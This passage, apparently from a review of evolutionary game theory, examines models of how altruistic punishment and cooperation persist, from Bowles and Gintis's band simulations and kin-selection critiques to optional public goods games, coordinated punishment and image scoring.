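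Everyone receives the same share of the food, (1 − yh)b. Each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, so someone who works half the time bears only a quarter of the full burden c. A selfish member's chance of expulsion, zh, rises with the share of punishers and with shirking. A punisher expects to lose kyh, because the one member it watches shirks with probability yh.

Selfish members choose h to suit themselves. If they believe that expulsion would cost them a, and if one ignores the small part of the lost food that would have been their own, their best choice is

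h = 1 − az/(2c),

or zero once z reaches 2c/a. With c = 0.1 and a = 0.3, they stop shirking altogether when two thirds of the band are punishers.

Suppose that each type makes up a third of a band, with b = 0.2, c = k = 0.1 and a = 0.3. Selfish members then shirk half the time. Before expulsions, a selfish member gains 0.142, an unconditional cooperator 0.067 and a punisher 0.050. Although punishers do worst, they also ostracize one selfish member in six, and removing these free-riders turns the growth of the selfish type inside the band into a decline of 0.025 per period.

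In a single band without expulsions or migration, all three types earn b − c = 0.1 if punishers are common enough to stop all shirking, so their shares can drift. If punishers are rarer than that, selfish members eventually replace the other two types, and universal selfishness is the only asymptotically stable state. Bowles and Gintis agree with their critics about what happens within a group, and if punishers last, it must be because of the links between groups.

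### Twenty groups of twenty

At the start of the simulation, all twenty bands consist of selfish people who differ only in how much they think ostracism would harm them. Children inherit this belief, and selection gradually makes it more accurate. A generation lasts four periods. In each period, a band admits newcomers equal to 3 per cent of its members, taken from exiles and from people who want to leave other bands. One child in a hundred has a different type from its parent. If a band falls below six members, it disbands, and people from the largest bands resettle the site.

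Cooperation can emerge after about 500 periods, or 125 generations. One band that happens to contain enough punishers is sufficient, because it grows, sends out migrants and resettles the sites of failed bands. With fifty bands, a high level of cooperation appeared after an average of about 1,500 periods, even when only one child in 500 differed from its parent. With twenty bands and still rarer mutations, it took about 30,000 periods. Bowles and Gintis think cooperation would have emerged more easily than even the fifty-band result suggests, because there were many more bands of early foragers and punishers needed to become common in only one.

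Averaged over the last 1,000 periods of 25 long runs, the population contained 37.2 per cent punishers, 24.6 per cent unconditional cooperators and 38.2 per cent selfish members. The average shirking rate was 11.1 per cent, so selfish members shirked about 29 per cent of the time. Results varied very little between runs. At any moment, 10 per cent of selfish members were in exile, compared with less than 0.5 per cent of punishers and of unconditional cooperators. Much of the selfish members' disadvantage thus came from the time they spent alone, when their fitness was −0.1.

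Individual bands change constantly in ways the averages don't show. One band formed in period 320, when settlers of all three types arrived in roughly equal numbers on a site that another band had left empty. The punishers soon drove out the selfish members, and unconditional cooperators took their place. From about period 330, the unconditional cooperators also began to replace the punishers, who were still at a disadvantage because they punished shirkers. By period 340 nearly everyone was an unconditional cooperator, with a few selfish members and hardly any punishers left. There had been very little shirking up to then.

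Now that expulsion was unlikely, the selfish members shirked more and did better than everyone else, and by period 350 they had displaced most of the unconditional cooperators. The band grew poorer and started to shrink. Near the end a couple of punishers arrived from elsewhere, and the selfish members worked harder for a while. But the expulsions also removed people the band could not spare. It fell below six members and disbanded in period 390, about seventeen generations after it began.

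Disbanding helps complete this cycle, but Bowles and Gintis found similar long-run results when bands broke up only after shrinking to a single member. Expulsion was far more important than disbanding in sending selfish members into exile. The results also changed little with the rates of immigration and emigration, whereas in the model of Boyd and colleagues a modest rise in mixing did a lot of harm.

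### Within groups and between groups

Bowles and Gintis used the Price equation, a standard piece of bookkeeping in evolutionary biology, to separate the two forces. Let xᵢ be the share of some type in group i and wᵢ the factor by which that group grows. If w̄ is the average of wᵢ, weighted by group size, the change in the type's share of the whole population satisfies

w̄ Δx = Cov(wᵢ, xᵢ) + E[wᵢ Δxᵢ].

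The covariance is positive if groups containing more of the type grow faster. The other term is the average change in the type's share inside groups. In the two-band example at the beginning of this section, punishers gained three percentage points from the faster growth of their main band and lost one inside the bands, a net gain of two.

Bowles and Gintis applied the equation to unconditional cooperators to explain why these cooperators do not take over. As Bowles and Gintis expected, unconditional cooperators gained within groups by leaving the punishing to others. They lost through competition between groups, because groups with many of them tended to fill up with shirkers and do badly. Over many thousands of periods, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

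The Price equation holds for any population, and its two terms must cancel whenever a type's share stays roughly constant, so the balance is not independent evidence for the theory. The signs of the terms are more informative, because if unconditional cooperators had also lost ground within groups, selection between groups would not have been what kept them from taking over.

### Group size and the dispersal of children

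Punishers rarely invaded a selfish population when groups started with more than about 120 members. The process depends on some groups having an unusually high share of punishers by chance, which is more likely in small groups. It could therefore explain punishment in foraging bands but not in villages or towns, unless punishment works differently there.

The simulated bands also contain relatives. Children stay in their parents' band until they migrate, die or are expelled, so punishers often live with relatives who also punish. Bowles and Gintis measured an average relatedness of about 10 per cent, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. To see how much this mattered, they sent newborns to bands chosen at random. Shirking averaged 11 per cent when every child stayed at home, about 18 per cent when half were sent away and 24 per cent when all were. Between the first and last of these cases, the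 share of punishers fell from 37 to 22 per cent.

Bowles and Gintis conclude that relatedness helps but is not necessary for high levels of cooperation. The test partly supports them, since cooperation did not collapse and three quarters of the work still got done. But shirking more than doubled, and the punishers' share fell by two fifths, to 22 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret because the mutation rate is high. One child in every hundred changes type, so mutation would keep producing some punishers even if selection were removing them everywhere.

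### Is competition between groups just kin selection?

Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007) argue in *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity* that kinship is essential to the evolution of helping and punishment. By kinship they mean that two people from the same group are more likely than two from different groups to have inherited a trait from a common ancestor or learned it from a common source. Their model has infinitely many groups of fixed size. Adults help one another, punish those who did not help, and then die. Some of their young stay in the group and others move to different groups, and all compete for a limited number of places.

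Suppose that helping and punishing always go together, as one inherited trait. In the letters used here, and with R for the relatedness between neighbours, rare punishers can then invade a population of defectors if

R(p + c + 2k) > c + k.

In one of their examples, c and k are both 0.01 and p is 0.5, so a relatedness of just under 4 per cent is enough. They put relatedness at about 9 per cent in groups of fifty when a tenth of the young leave home. With the previous section's values (c = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 4), relatedness would have to exceed 25 per cent.

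The condition does not include b, the benefit of helping. Helping lets neighbours raise more young, but those young compete with the helper's own for the same few places, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Punishers succeed because they harm people who lack the trait, which leaves more room for those who have it. Helping serves only as a sign of who carries the trait. Lehmann and colleagues compare this with the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, in which workers that carry a certain gene kill queens that lack it. They suspect that punishers in Bowles and Gintis's simulation also gained by weakening their local competitors.

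That suspicion fits Bowles and Gintis's simulation poorly. Lehmann and colleagues hold each group at a fixed size, so harming a neighbour directly makes room for a punisher's children. Bowles and Gintis let bands grow and shrink, and keep total numbers constant by removing people at random from the whole population. An expulsion therefore makes room for everybody, and a band whose members work hard can grow. Lehmann and colleagues also find that b no longer cancels out when generations overlap, as they do in the simulation.

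Their condition for invasion also leaves out unconditional cooperators, because in their model anyone who helps also punishes. Gintis and colleagues had made a similar point against Price, Cosmides and Tooby's proposal that people punish free-riders to stop them from getting ahead. They replied that a punisher competes not only with the free-rider but also with bystanders who cooperate and never punish. If punishment spreads by weakening free-riders, those bystanders gain as much as the punisher does without giving up anything to punish.

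Lehmann and colleagues allow for such bystanders in a further version, in which people can inherit helping from one parent and punishing from the other, or learn them from different people. If selection is weak, helping spreads when the share of punishers exceeds c/p, the same threshold as in a well-mixed population, but punishing spreads only if it directly increases the punisher's own number of offspring. With stronger selection, costly punishment can also spread if helping is already common enough, even at a net loss to the punisher, but it cannot start the process in a population of defectors. In Bowles and Gintis's model, each of the three types is passed on as a unit, although random mutations can turn a punisher into an unconditional cooperator.

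Relatedness may not be the right explanation either. Gardner and West argued in *Cooperation and Punishment, Especially in Humans* (2004) that it is not crucial, and that punishment is advantageous when individuals who punish more also receive more cooperation. This can happen because people behave better around those who are likely to punish them. In Bowles and Gintis's model, selfish members work harder when their band has more punishers. But the whole band shares the extra food, so punishers benefit more than others only if they tend to live in bands with many punishers. That can result from shared ancestry or from chance differences between small bands.

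Gintis and colleagues had conceded much of this before Lehmann and colleagues wrote. In 2003 they said that a gene for self-sacrifice dies out unless the people it helps also carry it or otherwise promote its spread, and that the behaviour in their models could not have evolved in a population without social structure. They called the process multilevel selection, while Lehmann and colleagues call it kinship. To the extent that both names refer to punishers living among punishers, the choice between them doesn't affect whether punishers survive. The two sides also use "altruistic" differently. Bowles and Gintis call punishers altruistic if they lose payoff by punishing. Lehmann and colleagues count surviving offspring, so they can classify the same act as selfish if it leaves more room for the punisher's children.

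Researchers still disagree about whether people who punish strangers in anonymous experiments are making a mistake. Lehmann and colleagues argue that if punishers evolved because they lived among other punishers, then subjects who punish strangers they will never meet again are misreading their situation, and that this behaviour is not adaptive under any model of group selection. Gintis and colleagues think such a mistake is unlikely.

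Lehmann and colleagues did not test the effect of wars or other group extinctions, which they say would by themselves select strongly for helping. They do show that selection for punishers depends on how people learn. If one teacher instructs many children, cultural relatedness can be much higher than genetic relatedness, which helps punishers. If people copy whoever does well, as in the model of Boyd and colleagues, and groups do not go extinct, selection for punishers is much weaker than under genetic inheritance. That agrees with Mesoudi's result that cooperation collapses without fights between groups.

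### What persists in these models

The models of competition between groups do not show that strong reciprocity is evolutionarily stable in Maynard Smith's strict sense, although Gintis and colleagues called it an evolutionarily stable strategy in 2003. In the crisis model, strong reciprocators spread only to an equilibrium share and coexist with self-regarding types. Bowles and Gintis found that punishers level off at 37 per cent in their model, and the band whose history they traced lost nearly all its punishers within about twenty periods.

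Herold's *Carrot or Stick* (2010) comes closer to a stable population of punishers. It studies how a taste for punishing hostile behaviour evolves among people who live in separate, randomly formed groups and adjust their behaviour to whoever is in their group. The taste either dies out or comes to dominate, even if nobody can see who has it. Because the groups form at random, kinship does not explain this result. But the result is about a willingness to punish, which does not reduce fitness as long as nobody provokes punishment.

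Bowles and Gintis claim only that strong reciprocity could have evolved in the way they describe. Their simulations support that claim for small bands when new bands regularly replace those that fail. Punishers then survive as part of a changing mixture, in which unconditional cooperators displace them in one band after another.

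## Other ways punishment might persist without reputation

Competition between groups offsets the disadvantage punishers have within their own group but does not remove it. Other theorists try to remove the disadvantage, or to show how punishers could return after it has eliminated them. Most keep the assumption of a single population whose members meet at random, and drop some other assumption behind the argument that punishers decline. A full explanation must show both how punishers resist unconditional cooperators when nearly everyone punishes and how they spread when nearly everyone defects, but most of the proposals explain only one.

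### Punishing people who fail to punish

Unconditional cooperators do well because nobody punishes them. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, lets punishers penalise them too. A punisher gives up k to take p from defectors, and gives up a fraction of that, qk, to take qp from cooperators who don't punish. Where there are no defectors and punishers have a share z of the population, a cooperator loses qpz and a punisher loses qk(1 − z). Punishers therefore do better as long as

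z > k/(k + p).

With k = 0.5 and p = 4, as before, punishers displace cooperators once punishers exceed 11 per cent of the population. The fraction q cancels out, so Fowler concludes that the penalty for not punishing can be arbitrarily small or infrequent. In his model, nobody fails to contribute by accident. If people do so at rate e, punishers also lose ke by punishing these accidents, and the penalty must outweigh that loss. For e = 0.05, q must be at least 0.6 per cent, which is still very small.

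Boyd and Richerson showed in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992) that this kind of punishment can maintain any custom. The calculation above does not include the benefit b, so the custom need not benefit anyone. Suppose a band requires every man to knock out a front tooth. This does nobody any good, but if the others punish both those who refuse and those who fail to punish refusal, each man does best by obeying and enforcing the rule. Punishment of this kind therefore doesn't explain why the custom should be to share meat. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, trace the popularity of cultural group selection to this result, because theorists then needed a process that would favor cooperative customs over others.

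Fowler thinks the implication is too broad. If people can live on a fixed income outside the joint project, they will leave any project that yields less, so punishers can enforce only rules that make members better off than outsiders. This limit applies to a hunting party, but not to a band whose members have nowhere else to go.

In *Punish and Perish?*, Antoci and Zarri (2011) study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can punish and reward, and find that punishers survive only if they sanction cooperators. If they sanction only defectors, cooperators who don't punish (second-order free-riders) make punishing maladaptive, and cooperation breaks down. The problem is worse if punishers also pay to reward cooperators, since second-order free-riders receive the rewards too. Punishers who sanction cooperators are harsher than the strong reciprocators in Gintis's definition, who don't punish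 people who do their share.

All this assumes that punishers can identify cooperators who do not punish. In a band where everybody hunts, a man who would punish shirkers looks the same as one who would not. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) object in *Via Freedom to Coercion* that punishers in Fowler's model penalise cooperators even when there are no defectors. In their model, cooperators risk a penalty only if their group contains a defector whom they could have punished. When mutations are rare, punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom all present together, so penalising cooperators makes hardly any difference, and drift can again replace punishers with cooperators.

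Accidental lapses would expose some cooperators as non-punishers, since bystanders reveal themselves when they let a lapse go unpunished. But a bystander also saves k each time he doesn't punish, so the penalty for not punishing has to be greater than k, and Fowler's vanishingly small penalty is no longer enough. Fowler's punishers also penalise those who punish shirkers but do not punish bystanders. Henrich and Boyd call the idea of punishment continuing through infinitely many levels cogent, but think it looks like a mathematical trick.

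Even where everything is visible, punishing non-punishers only helps punishers who are already common. A lone punisher among defectors still has everyone to punish.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd's own solution drops the assumption that strategies spread only by payoff. People in their model tend to copy whoever does well, but they also have some tendency to copy whatever most people do. If x is the share of people with some habit, it changes in each round of copying by

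Δx = x(1 − x)[(1 − a)D + a(2x − 1)].

D is the payoff advantage of the habit, scaled so that the largest possible difference is 1, and a is the weight people give to the majority. The last term is positive when more than half the population has the habit and negative when fewer do.

Without punishment, contributors always do worse than defectors by the largest possible difference, so D = −1. Conformity could then preserve contributing only if a were greater than one half, even if everyone contributed at the start. Henrich and Boyd reject a value that high because no new practice, however useful, could ever spread in such a society.

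Punishing needs much less conformity to sustain it. Once punishers are common, they earn only slightly less than cooperators who don't punish, because the only defections left to punish are accidental. The weight on conformity therefore needs to be about ek/p. With e = 0.05, k = 0.5 and p = 4, that is about 0.65 per cent, lower than the 1.6 per cent that Wolff's model requires. Conformity then sustains contributions indirectly, by keeping up the threat of punishment that deters free-riding.

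If people give the majority even less weight than this, Henrich and Boyd add further levels, at which people punish those who failed to punish at the level below. People have to punish at these levels only when two or more errors coincide, so the payoff gap is multiplied at each level by about ne, where n is the group size and e is the error rate. In a group of ten with 5 per cent errors, the gap halves at every level. Some level is therefore stable however weak conformity is, and it stabilises all the levels beneath it. However, the gap shrinks only if e is below 1/n, so in a village of 100 people the error rate would have to be below 1 per cent.

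Conformity makes it harder for punishment to get started. With a 5 per cent weight on conformity and the same payoffs, punishers must be about 56 per cent of the population before their share grows, even if nearly everyone is contributing. Universal defection is also stable, as Henrich and Boyd acknowledge. They use cultural group selection to explain how cooperation spreads, and suggest that people in poor, uncooperative groups copy their more prosperous neighbours.

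Their model also suggests how a cultural habit could become an inborn disposition. Once a group reliably punishes lapses, people who are genetically less prone to lapse lose less to punishment, so natural selection can favour genes for cooperating and punishing. However, Henrich and Boyd point out that people may learn norms one activity at a time, and cooperate in fishing but not in war. Someone with a general inclination to cooperate would then take risks in battle that nobody else was taking.

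### Freedom to stay out

In the models so far, everyone has to take part in the joint project. Fowler's model drops this assumption by adding abstainers, who neither contribute to the public good nor share in it and receive a fixed income instead. If most participants are defectors, there is little to share, and abstainers do better. Punishers can then invade a population of abstainers. Fowler proves that an all-punisher population is the only evolutionarily stable one if being punished is worse than contributing and full cooperation yields more than the fixed income. If he were right, punishers would spread even when rare and would then persist.

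His payoffs make the invasion too easy. A lone contributor among abstainers receives the whole return on his contribution, although a joint effort needs more than one person. Punishers also penalise cooperators for failing to punish, even when there is no defector to reveal that failure. Hauert and two colleagues corrected both points in 2006. In a very large population, their model either settled on a mixture of punishers and cooperators or kept oscillating without any punishers, depending on the starting point. *Via Freedom to Coercion*, which all three co-wrote, considers this analysis inconclusive, because slight changes in such a model can alter its outcome, and studies finite populations instead, where chance plays a part.

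The model has a population of 100. In each round, five people drawn at random may join a public goods game or stay out for a fixed income of 1. Anyone who joins alone also receives the fixed income, since there is no game. Each contributor gives up c = 1, and the game triples all contributions and divides the total equally among those who joined. Each punisher then gives up k = 0.3 for every defector in the group to reduce that defector's payoff by p = 1. Each participant nets 2 if all contribute and 0 if all defect.

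Hauert and colleagues assume that people are more likely to copy others with higher payoffs, and that occasionally someone tries a strategy at random. If these random trials are very rare, the population nearly always consists of a single type, and they can calculate how much of the time it spends with each.

| Rules of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
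| Everyone must take part | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| People may abstain, nobody can punish | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| People may abstain, punishers fine defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| People may abstain, punishers fine defectors and abstainers equally | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

When everyone must take part, punishers cannot spread in a population of defectors. A punisher in a group with four defectors gets back 0.6 of its contribution and loses 1.2 by punishing them, so it finishes at −1.6, while each defector finishes at −0.4. Even a population that starts with only punishers ends up defecting in the long run.

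The option to abstain makes universal defection one stage of a cycle rather than a dead end. Defectors earn nothing when everyone defects, while an abstainer earns 1, so abstainers take over. A single contributor among abstainers has nobody to play with and also earns 1, but if a second appears by chance, the two can earn 2 each whenever they meet. Defecting in such a small group lowers a player's own payoff, because each contribution in a pair returns 1.5 to the person who made it, compared with only 0.6 in a full group of five. As more people join, the groups grow and defecting becomes profitable again. Defectors then overrun the contributors and restart the cycle if the contributors are unconditional cooperators, but cannot invade if they are punishers.

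Punishers dominate for so long because other strategies rarely replace them. A single abstainer among defectors has a 25 per cent chance of taking over the population, a defector among cooperators 8 per cent, and a punisher or cooperator among abstainers 7 per cent. A cooperator among punishers has only a 1 per cent chance, because the two earn the same and one individual in a population of 100 can then take over only by luck. When cooperators do take over, defectors replace them, abstainers replace the defectors, and punishers eventually return. The option to abstain therefore doesn't make punishers an ESS. Drift still displaces them, just as it does in compulsory play, but abstaining lets them recover afterwards.

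Hauert and colleagues leave out accidental failures to contribute. With a 5 per cent error rate, a punisher in a group of five would lose about 0.06 per game by fining people who had meant to contribute, and a cooperator's chance of replacing the punishers would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. If the other chances stayed the same, punishers would prevail about 59 per cent of the time instead of 72 per cent. Errors matter more in larger populations. Among 1,000 people, they would raise the cooperator's chance from 0.1 per cent, which is due to luck alone, to about 1.3 per cent.

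Fining abstainers as well as defectors makes matters worse, as the bottom row of the table shows. It protects punishers once they are established, but the first punisher to appear among abstainers has to fine everybody, and its chance of taking over drops from 7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Hauert and colleagues conclude that increasing compulsion reduces cooperation.

The result applies only when people who opt out of a project also forgo its benefits. Hauert and colleagues mention collecting mushrooms instead of joining the hunt, and growing potatoes on one's own plot instead of adding it to an overgrazed common. They accept that nobody can opt out of the climate. A man who stays home while others defend the camp still benefits if they succeed, so in the model he is a defector, not an abstainer.

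### When anybody can punish anybody

In the model of Hauert and colleagues, only contributors can punish. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed that restriction. Each player contributes, defects or abstains, and may then punish contributors, defectors, abstainers or any combination, which makes 24 strategies. They calculated the long-run outcome for 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs. On average, players cooperated 34 per cent of the time when nobody could punish and 87 per cent when only contributors could punish and only defectors could be punished. With all 24 strategies, cooperation fell back to 34 per cent.

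Punishment now protects each stage of the cycle equally well, so the cycle can get stuck at any stage instead of only at cooperation. Abstainers who punish contributors can keep contributors from invading, and defectors who punish abstainers can keep abstainers out. People punished contributors, defectors and abstainers about equally often. Cooperation stayed below one half in more than 98 per cent of the payoff sets. The exceptions combined very productive public goods with punishment so weak that it hardly protected anyone. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment serves to keep out competitors, whatever the punisher's own strategy. Boyd and Richerson similarly found that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, but here punishment also evolves from rarity.

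In this model, abstainers skip the public goods game but can still punish those who played it, and defectors can punish them in turn. García and Traulsen replied in 2012 that the outcome depends on this, and that cooperation recovers if abstainers neither punish nor suffer punishment. Defectors then cannot use punishment to stop abstainers from displacing them, and abstainers cannot use it to stop contributors. Defectors can still punish contributors, but this does not protect them from abstainers. Only punishers of defectors can still stop the cycle.

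Which version is realistic depends on what abstaining involves. Rand and Nowak's version fits better if abstainers still have contact with the group, like someone who gathers mushrooms alone but sleeps in the hunters' camp and can quarrel with them in the evening. The other version fits better if abstainers are out of reach, like families who have moved to another valley. Neither version explains how punishers could persist where participation is compulsory. Rand and Nowak find that when all the punishing strategies are available and no one can abstain, defectors who punish cooperators are always the most common type.

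### Returns that depend on who contributes

The models above multiply contributions by a fixed number, but returns can depend on how many people contribute. Two hunters, for example, may catch nothing where five could surround the herd. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* lets the multiplier depend on how many members of a group are cooperators and how many are punishers. It assumes that mutations are rare and that payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy. Under those conditions, the long-run shares of the strategies depend only on the multipliers in all-cooperator and all-punisher groups.

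If only the total number of contributors matters, the two multipliers are equal, and punishers are always more common than cooperators in the long run. For example, take 100 people who play in groups of five, with c = 1, p = 0.1 and k = 0.01. Selection keeps cooperators above a third of the population on average if a full group multiplies contributions by more than 5.21. For punishers, the multiplier only has to exceed 4.26. The threshold for cooperators would be the same without punishers.

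The assumptions behind this apparent solution to the second-order free-rider problem largely remove the problem. Because mutations are so rare, a population contains at most two types at a time. When only punishers and cooperators are present, there is nobody to punish and both earn the same. When punishers face defectors, there are no cooperators to profit from the punishment, and each fine takes more from the defector than imposing it takes from the punisher. The effects are also small. With a multiplier of 5 and the selection strength used in most of the simulations, the formula gives about 35 per cent punishers, 33 per cent cooperators and 32 per cent defectors.

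Punishers can do much better if groups of punishers are more productive than groups of cooperators, even when punishers lose a lot by punishing. The model doesn't explain why groups of punishers would be more productive, given that a group of five punishers and a group of five cooperators put in the same effort when nobody shirks.

### Acting only when enough others will

A lone punisher does badly among defectors because it punishes all of them by itself. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model punishers who first find out whether they have support. This assumption comes from fieldwork on groups whose members gossip about an offender and act together once most of them agree.

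People meet in groups of 18 that last 25 periods on average. Punishers begin by signaling that they are willing to punish, at some loss to themselves. If at least t others signal too, the punishers contribute and jointly punish whoever doesn't. Otherwise they defect like everybody else and lose only what it took to signal. Non-punishers defect until the group punishes them, and contribute from then on. Each punisher also loses less when more people punish, because a shirker who faces several people is less likely to fight back. One punisher acting alone would lose k, but each of four would lose only k/16, so that together they lose a quarter of k.

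Second-order free-riders gain less here, because one person's decision can determine whether the whole group cooperates. If a group has exactly t + 1 punishers and one of them stops, the rest stop as well and cooperation collapses, so the quitter loses too. In groups with more punishers than that, a punisher gains by quitting, and in groups with fewer, punishers signal for no benefit. Punishers and non-punishers do equally well at some stable mixture of the two. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also added a type that never punishes but contributes from the start if enough others signal. This type replaced the non-punishers and left the share of punishers about the same.

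Signalling alone does not enable punishers to spread when they are rare. When groups form at random, a rare punisher is usually alone in its group and signals at a loss because nobody responds, so a population without punishers is also stable. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles then assume a relatedness of 7 per cent within groups, their rough estimate for human foragers. Rare punishers can now invade if a contribution yields four times its cost and they need no more than three others before they act, but they cannot if it yields only twice its cost. With a threshold of three, four punishers in a group of 18 are enough to achieve about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher thresholds would bring.

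In the model, punishers are stable as part of a mixture, and they can spread if there is kinship or something like it. The model also needs a signal that reduces the sender's fitness enough to deter liars, who would signal to trigger punishment and then leave the others to carry it out.

*When Punishment Pays* (2013) objects that if everyone can agree to punish, they could agree to cooperate instead, and no punishment would be needed. This objection doesn't quite apply to the model, in which four people can coerce fourteen who have agreed to nothing. But it raises the question of why people would keep a promise to punish. In the model, they keep it because punishers inherit a strategy of signalling and then punishing, and signalling lowers their payoff enough to make doing only one of the two unprofitable.

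Boyd, Gintis and Bowles say that punishing is not altruistic at the stable mixture in randomly formed groups, because punishers on average gain back what they lose by punishing. It may be altruistic when groups include relatives. Two of the three are leading theorists of strong reciprocity, yet the punishers in their model act only when enough others in the group are also willing to punish. Strong reciprocators who punished regardless would have a threshold of zero, and they cannot invade unless cooperation is so productive that a lone punisher benefits from punishing the whole group.

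### Making the target cooperate

In the argument that punishers lose ground, punishment only harms defectors. They keep defecting after they lose p, and their numbers fall only because others stop copying them. Real shirkers often start working after being punished. Krasnow and colleagues describe another model from 1992, in which Boyd and Richerson allowed for this. Rare punishers could spread if they gained more from the extra work than they lost by punishing. Once punishers were common, cooperators who didn't punish could benefit from them, and defectors could benefit from the cooperators. All three types persisted together.

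*When Punishment Pays* derives a condition for when punishing repays the punisher in repeated games. Each contribution gives every member of the group b/n, so contributing has a net cost of c − b/n. Suppose that a defector responds to a loss of p by contributing until the net cost of doing so adds up to p. That takes p/(c − b/n) contributions, and the punisher receives b/n from each. Punishing is therefore profitable if

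k < p(b/n)/(c − b/n),

which is the same as b/c > nk/(k + p).

Many laboratory experiments use groups of about three, double each contribution, and let a player give up 1 to make another player lose 3. By this formula, a player who spends 1 on punishment gets back 6, given enough further rounds. In simulations with these values, punishers and cooperators both spread from near zero, and players ended up choosing the cooperative strategy 94 per cent of the time. About half of them were punishers. When defectors could not respond to punishment, cooperation stayed near 1 per cent. It reached only 12 per cent when groups met once, but was nearly as high with four meetings as with twenty.

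The larger the group, the more productive the project must be. If the ratio of k to p is 1 to 3, a contribution must be worth more than twice its cost in a group of eight and more than five times its cost in a group of twenty. In Bowles and Gintis's bands of twenty, it is worth only twice its cost, so this kind of self-interest would not sustain punishment there.

Krasnow and colleagues think large groups are less of an obstacle, because nobody has to punish every free-rider. In their simulation, each person inherits one probability of cooperating without pressure and a separate probability of punishing a free-rider. Anyone who is punished remembers the punisher and from then on always cooperates when that person is in the group. A punisher loses 1 and the target loses only 0.9, so nobody can get ahead simply by harming rivals.

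In a typical run with groups of five, people evolved to cooperate unprompted about 90 per cent of the time and to punish about one free-rider in five, so a free-rider watched by four others had a 59 per cent chance of being punished. In groups of 25, if each person has only a 10 per cent chance of punishing, there is roughly a 90 per cent chance that somebody will. Cooperation reached about 95 per cent in some of these larger groups. People punished more when they kept moving between overlapping groups than when they stayed in one group for life, because new acquaintances have not yet learned whom to respect.

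These results depend on high returns from contributing, though. In the run with groups of five, a contribution of 1 gives 0.8 to every member, including the contributor, who therefore loses only 0.2. Two people in that run could expect to meet about 50 times, so one act of punishment could bring the punisher as much as 40. At the same rate, a contribution of 1 in a group of twenty produces a total of 16, a return that few kinds of hunting or fishing can match.

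Both models also assume that shirkers give in. *When Punishment Pays* accounts for retaliation only by raising the punisher's loss until it equals the target's, and by its formula a punisher in a group of three still gets back 2 for every 1 given up. But Wolff's retaliators hit back until the punisher gives up, and they succeed when play is likely to continue, which is also when reforming a shirker brings the most gain. People cannot punish cooperators in either model, so Rand and Nowak's objection remains unanswered here too.

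*When Punishment Pays* suggests that people punish strangers in one-off experiments because of a tendency that benefits them in repeated interactions. They fit Gintis's definition of strong reciprocators, since they punish without expecting anything in return, but their tendency to punish is a product of direct reciprocity. Whether they count as strong reciprocators therefore depends on whether the term describes the tendency or its evolutionary origin.

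Krasnow and colleagues tested whether punishing could evolve when punishers could not gain from a target's later cooperation. To rule out that gain, they erased everyone's memory of who had punished them. Averaged over all settings, the probability of punishing a free-rider fell from 7.9 to 1.4 per cent. It stayed above zero mainly where contributing had no net cost and free-riding was hardly a problem.

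## How reputation protects those who refuse to help free-riders

Someone who refuses to help a free-rider, unlike a punisher, loses nothing unless the refusal damages his reputation. In the best-known early model of indirect reciprocity, it does, so refusers do worse than unconditional cooperators, much as punishers do. In later models, people judge refusals differently, which reverses this result.

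### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, give each player a public image score. It starts at zero, rises by one whenever the player helps and falls by one whenever the player refuses, whoever the recipient was. A player's strategy is the minimum score a recipient must have to get help. Players with a very low minimum are unconditional cooperators, and those with a very high one are defectors. Players with a minimum of zero are discriminators, who help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as refused.

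In one simulation, 100 players with random strategies formed 125 pairs per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each player had 2.5 interactions on average, so hardly anyone met the same partner twice. After 166 generations, every player was a discriminator.

Nowak and Sigmund also found that people must know a recipient's score with a probability q greater than c/b. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that discriminators help anyone whose score they don't know. Among themselves they earn b − c from each pair of turns, one as donor and one as recipient. A defector gets b from donors who don't know its score and nothing from the rest, so it earns (1 − q)b on average. Discriminators do better if q > c/b, so if b = 2 and c = 1, donors must know the recipient's score more than half the time.

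That condition keeps out defectors but not unconditional cooperators. When Nowak and Sigmund gave one child in a thousand a random strategy, cooperation and defection alternated endlessly. Unconditional cooperators spread among the discriminators by drift, defectors then invaded, and discriminators eventually displaced the defectors. This is the same indirect invasion that removes punishers. Cooperation was more robust when defectors tried to invade more often, because drift then had less time to replace the discriminators between attempts.

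### One accident and three people

Errors make image scoring much less stable. As an example, let b = 2 and c = 1, with a 95 per cent chance of another round, and let each person give once and receive once per round. For simplicity, people in this example remember only whether somebody helped at the last opportunity.

Ben means to take food to a neighbour but falls ill, so he gets a bad image. In the next round Ben needs food, and Ada has to decide whether to bring him some. If she refuses, she saves 1, but other people see only that she refused. When Ada later needs help, Cleo turns her away, and Ada misses out on 2. This later round has a 95 per cent chance of taking place, so refusing Ben saves Ada 1 but loses her 1.9 on average.

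Ada would have done better to help Ben, as an unconditional cooperator would. By refusing, she ends up 0.9 behind such a cooperator, more than the 0.5 that a punisher gives up in the earlier examples. If there are no accidents and no defectors, nobody has a bad image, so discriminators and unconditional cooperators do equally well. When accidents give some players a bad image, discriminators refuse to help them and do worse than unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators then replace the discriminators, which allows defectors to invade.

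Cleo has now refused somebody too, so the next person will refuse her. If everyone discriminates in this way and one in twenty attempts to help fails, the share of people with a good image falls by 5 per cent every round and drops below half after fourteen rounds. Nowak and Sigmund's running scores reduce this effect, because someone who has helped several times can refuse once or twice and still get help, although each refusal brings them closer to being refused.

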